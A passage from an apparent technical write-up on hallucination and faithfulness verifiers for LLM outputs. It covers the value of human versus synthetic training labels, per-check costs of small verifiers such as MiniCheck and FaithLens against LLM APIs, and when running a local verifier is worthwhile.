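| GPT-5.2 | 89.2 | 86.2 |

Before self-play, the small model had the best score on RAGTruth and the worst on every other dataset. Self-play lowered its RAGTruth score and raised its scores on the others. The RAGTruth sample has only 93 claims, so a five-point difference there could be due to chance. The contrast with the other datasets is larger and fits the idea that a verifier trained on human labels mainly learns the standard of the dataset they come from. A developer whose documents resemble RAGTruth's would benefit from its labels, but one checking legal contracts might not.

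### Mixing human and synthetic data

Most verifiers trained on synthetic data also learn from some human labels. For example, the human-labeled dataset ANLI supplied 14,000 of MiniCheck 7B's 35,000 training examples and more than two thirds of ClearCheck's.

Ashok and May (2024) measured how much a small share of human data matters in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*. They used four datasets for checking claims and four for answering questions. They gave GPT-3.5 each dataset's source texts and some human-made examples, and had it generate new examples. They then replaced the human training data with synthetic data in stages, keeping the total amount fixed, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each mixture.

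On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human data with synthetic data did little harm to performance, but replacing the last 10% lowered it considerably. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including just 125 human ones reliably improved performance over purely synthetic data. The pattern held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic examples.

The human data could have had an unfair advantage because it came from the same collection as the test. Ashok and May therefore also trained on some claim-checking datasets and tested on another. Accuracy was still lower with more synthetic data.

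They also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match 200 human ones. They fitted a curve to the scores of models trained on x synthetic examples:

y = a₀ + a₁ × log(x)

If adding 200 human examples raises the score to y*, the equivalent amount of synthetic data is exp((y* − a₀) / a₁). On WANLI, an entailment dataset, adding the 200 human examples improved the score as much as adding about 17,700 synthetic ones, on average. On FEVER, the equivalent was about 1,200, and some estimates were negative because performance had stopped improving. The exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in the estimated amount of data, and Ashok and May warn against taking the numbers literally.

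The averages give a rough way to compare prices. A human example is the better buy if it costs less than about 88 times as much as a synthetic one on WANLI, or less than about six times as much on FEVER. At PsiloQA's price of 0.8 cents per synthetic example, a 20-cent crowdworker label costs 25 times as much, so it would be worth buying for WANLI but not for FEVER. A $1.67 label costs about 210 times as much and would not be worth buying for either.

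This experiment used simple prompting, so the share of human data may matter less when the synthetic data is built as carefully as MiniCheck's. The benefit may also depend on where the human data comes from, since the translated news summaries that Alfano and colleagues tried didn't help.

### What a check costs

*MiniCheck* priced its 770-million-parameter verifier by timing it on a GPU that rents for $0.80 an hour. Si and colleagues used the same hourly price for FaithLens. For the LLMs, both papers used what the API calls cost:

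| Verifier | Date | Checks | Total cost | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770M | April 2024 | 13,000 | $0.24 | $0.02 |
| GPT-4 | April 2024 | 13,000 | $107 | $8.23 |
| FaithLens | December 2025 | 1,200 | $0.10 | $0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | December 2025 | 1,200 | $1.20 | $1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | December 2025 | 1,200 | $11.40 | $9.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1,200 | $15.30 | $12.75 |

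In 2024, GPT-4 cost about 450 times as much as MiniCheck for nearly the same balanced accuracy (75.3 versus 74.7). In 2025, GPT-5.2 cost about 150 times as much as FaithLens. But DeepSeek cost only 12 times as much and scored two points lower, so comparing a small verifier only with the most expensive LLM exaggerates the saving.

LLM prices are also falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a September summary of research by Epoch AI, estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the price gap between GPT-4 and MiniCheck would have closed by about September 2026. By the end of 2026, DeepSeek's level of performance would cost about as much as FaithLens did, and by the end of 2027, so would GPT-5.2's.

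These dates are uncertain. The estimate comes from maths, science and games, and the price decline slows from 75-fold a year when a score is first reached to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. A small verifier's costs also fall, though more slowly, as renting a GPU gets cheaper.

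Si and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of how fast the price of checking faithfulness has fallen. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 76.1 and cost $7.30. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning, released in late 2025, scored 76.8 and cost $0.80. The price fell ninefold in about a year and a half, or roughly fourfold a year. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a cheaper model may have reached the same score.

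### When a small verifier is worth it

The published costs for small verifiers apply only if the GPU is always busy. Keeping one available all month costs about $576 at $0.80 an hour, however few claims it checks. For the same money, a developer could buy about 45,000 checks from GPT-5.2 or 576,000 from DeepSeek at the prices above. A service that checks a few thousand claims a month should therefore use an LLM, unless it can save up its claims and check them together on a GPU rented for an hour.

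High volumes are common, though, because one response can need many checks. According to LLM-AggreFact's leaderboard page, checking a response with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which checks statements in peer reviews against the paper under review, avoids sending the whole paper to an LLM for every statement. An LLM that doesn't see the paper writes out the statements to check, and a cheaper decision model checks them.

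Using a verifier to train another model takes even more checks. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to make an LLM more faithful, with 10,000 questions, eight answers to each and ten claims per answer. One pass through the questions requires 800,000 checks, which would cost about $10,200 with GPT-5.2, $800 with DeepSeek and $67 with FaithLens. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) chose MiniCheck 7B for this kind of checking, partly because it is efficient.

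The synthetic data costs little. At DeepSeek's price in the table, generating reasoning for the 35,554 examples in FaithLens's first stage would cost about $36. Engineers' time probably costs far more, so a developer should first try an existing verifier, such as one of MiniCheck's public models.

Small verifiers can be slow. Judging by published costs, one GPU runs about 12 checks a second with the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck and fewer than three with FaithLens, which writes out its reasoning. A biography needing 205 checks would take about 17 seconds with MiniCheck and 77 with FaithLens. An API can process many checks at once and might finish sooner. When a user is waiting for an answer, a verifier that outputs only a label is the better choice.

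Privacy is a reason to run a verifier locally even at low volume. *ThinknCheck* (2026), which introduces a family of small verifiers, lists privacy and data security among the concerns about large closed models. A hospital, for example, may be unable to send patient notes to an outside company. It could run a general open model instead of a trained verifier, and Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best models that run on a consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less. But those comparisons use general benchmarks. On RAGTruth, Qwen3-32B averaged 69.6 without training for the task, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B averaged 78.9 after training on human labels.

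A small verifier also has to be able to handle the type of document it checks. CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data, is not among Si and colleagues' twelve tasks. When Seo and colleagues tested models on CoverBench, MiniCheck 7B scored 59.3 and ClearCheck 66.0, while o1 with worked examples scored 75.1. For documents like these, a developer would need to train the verifier on similar examples or pay for a larger model.
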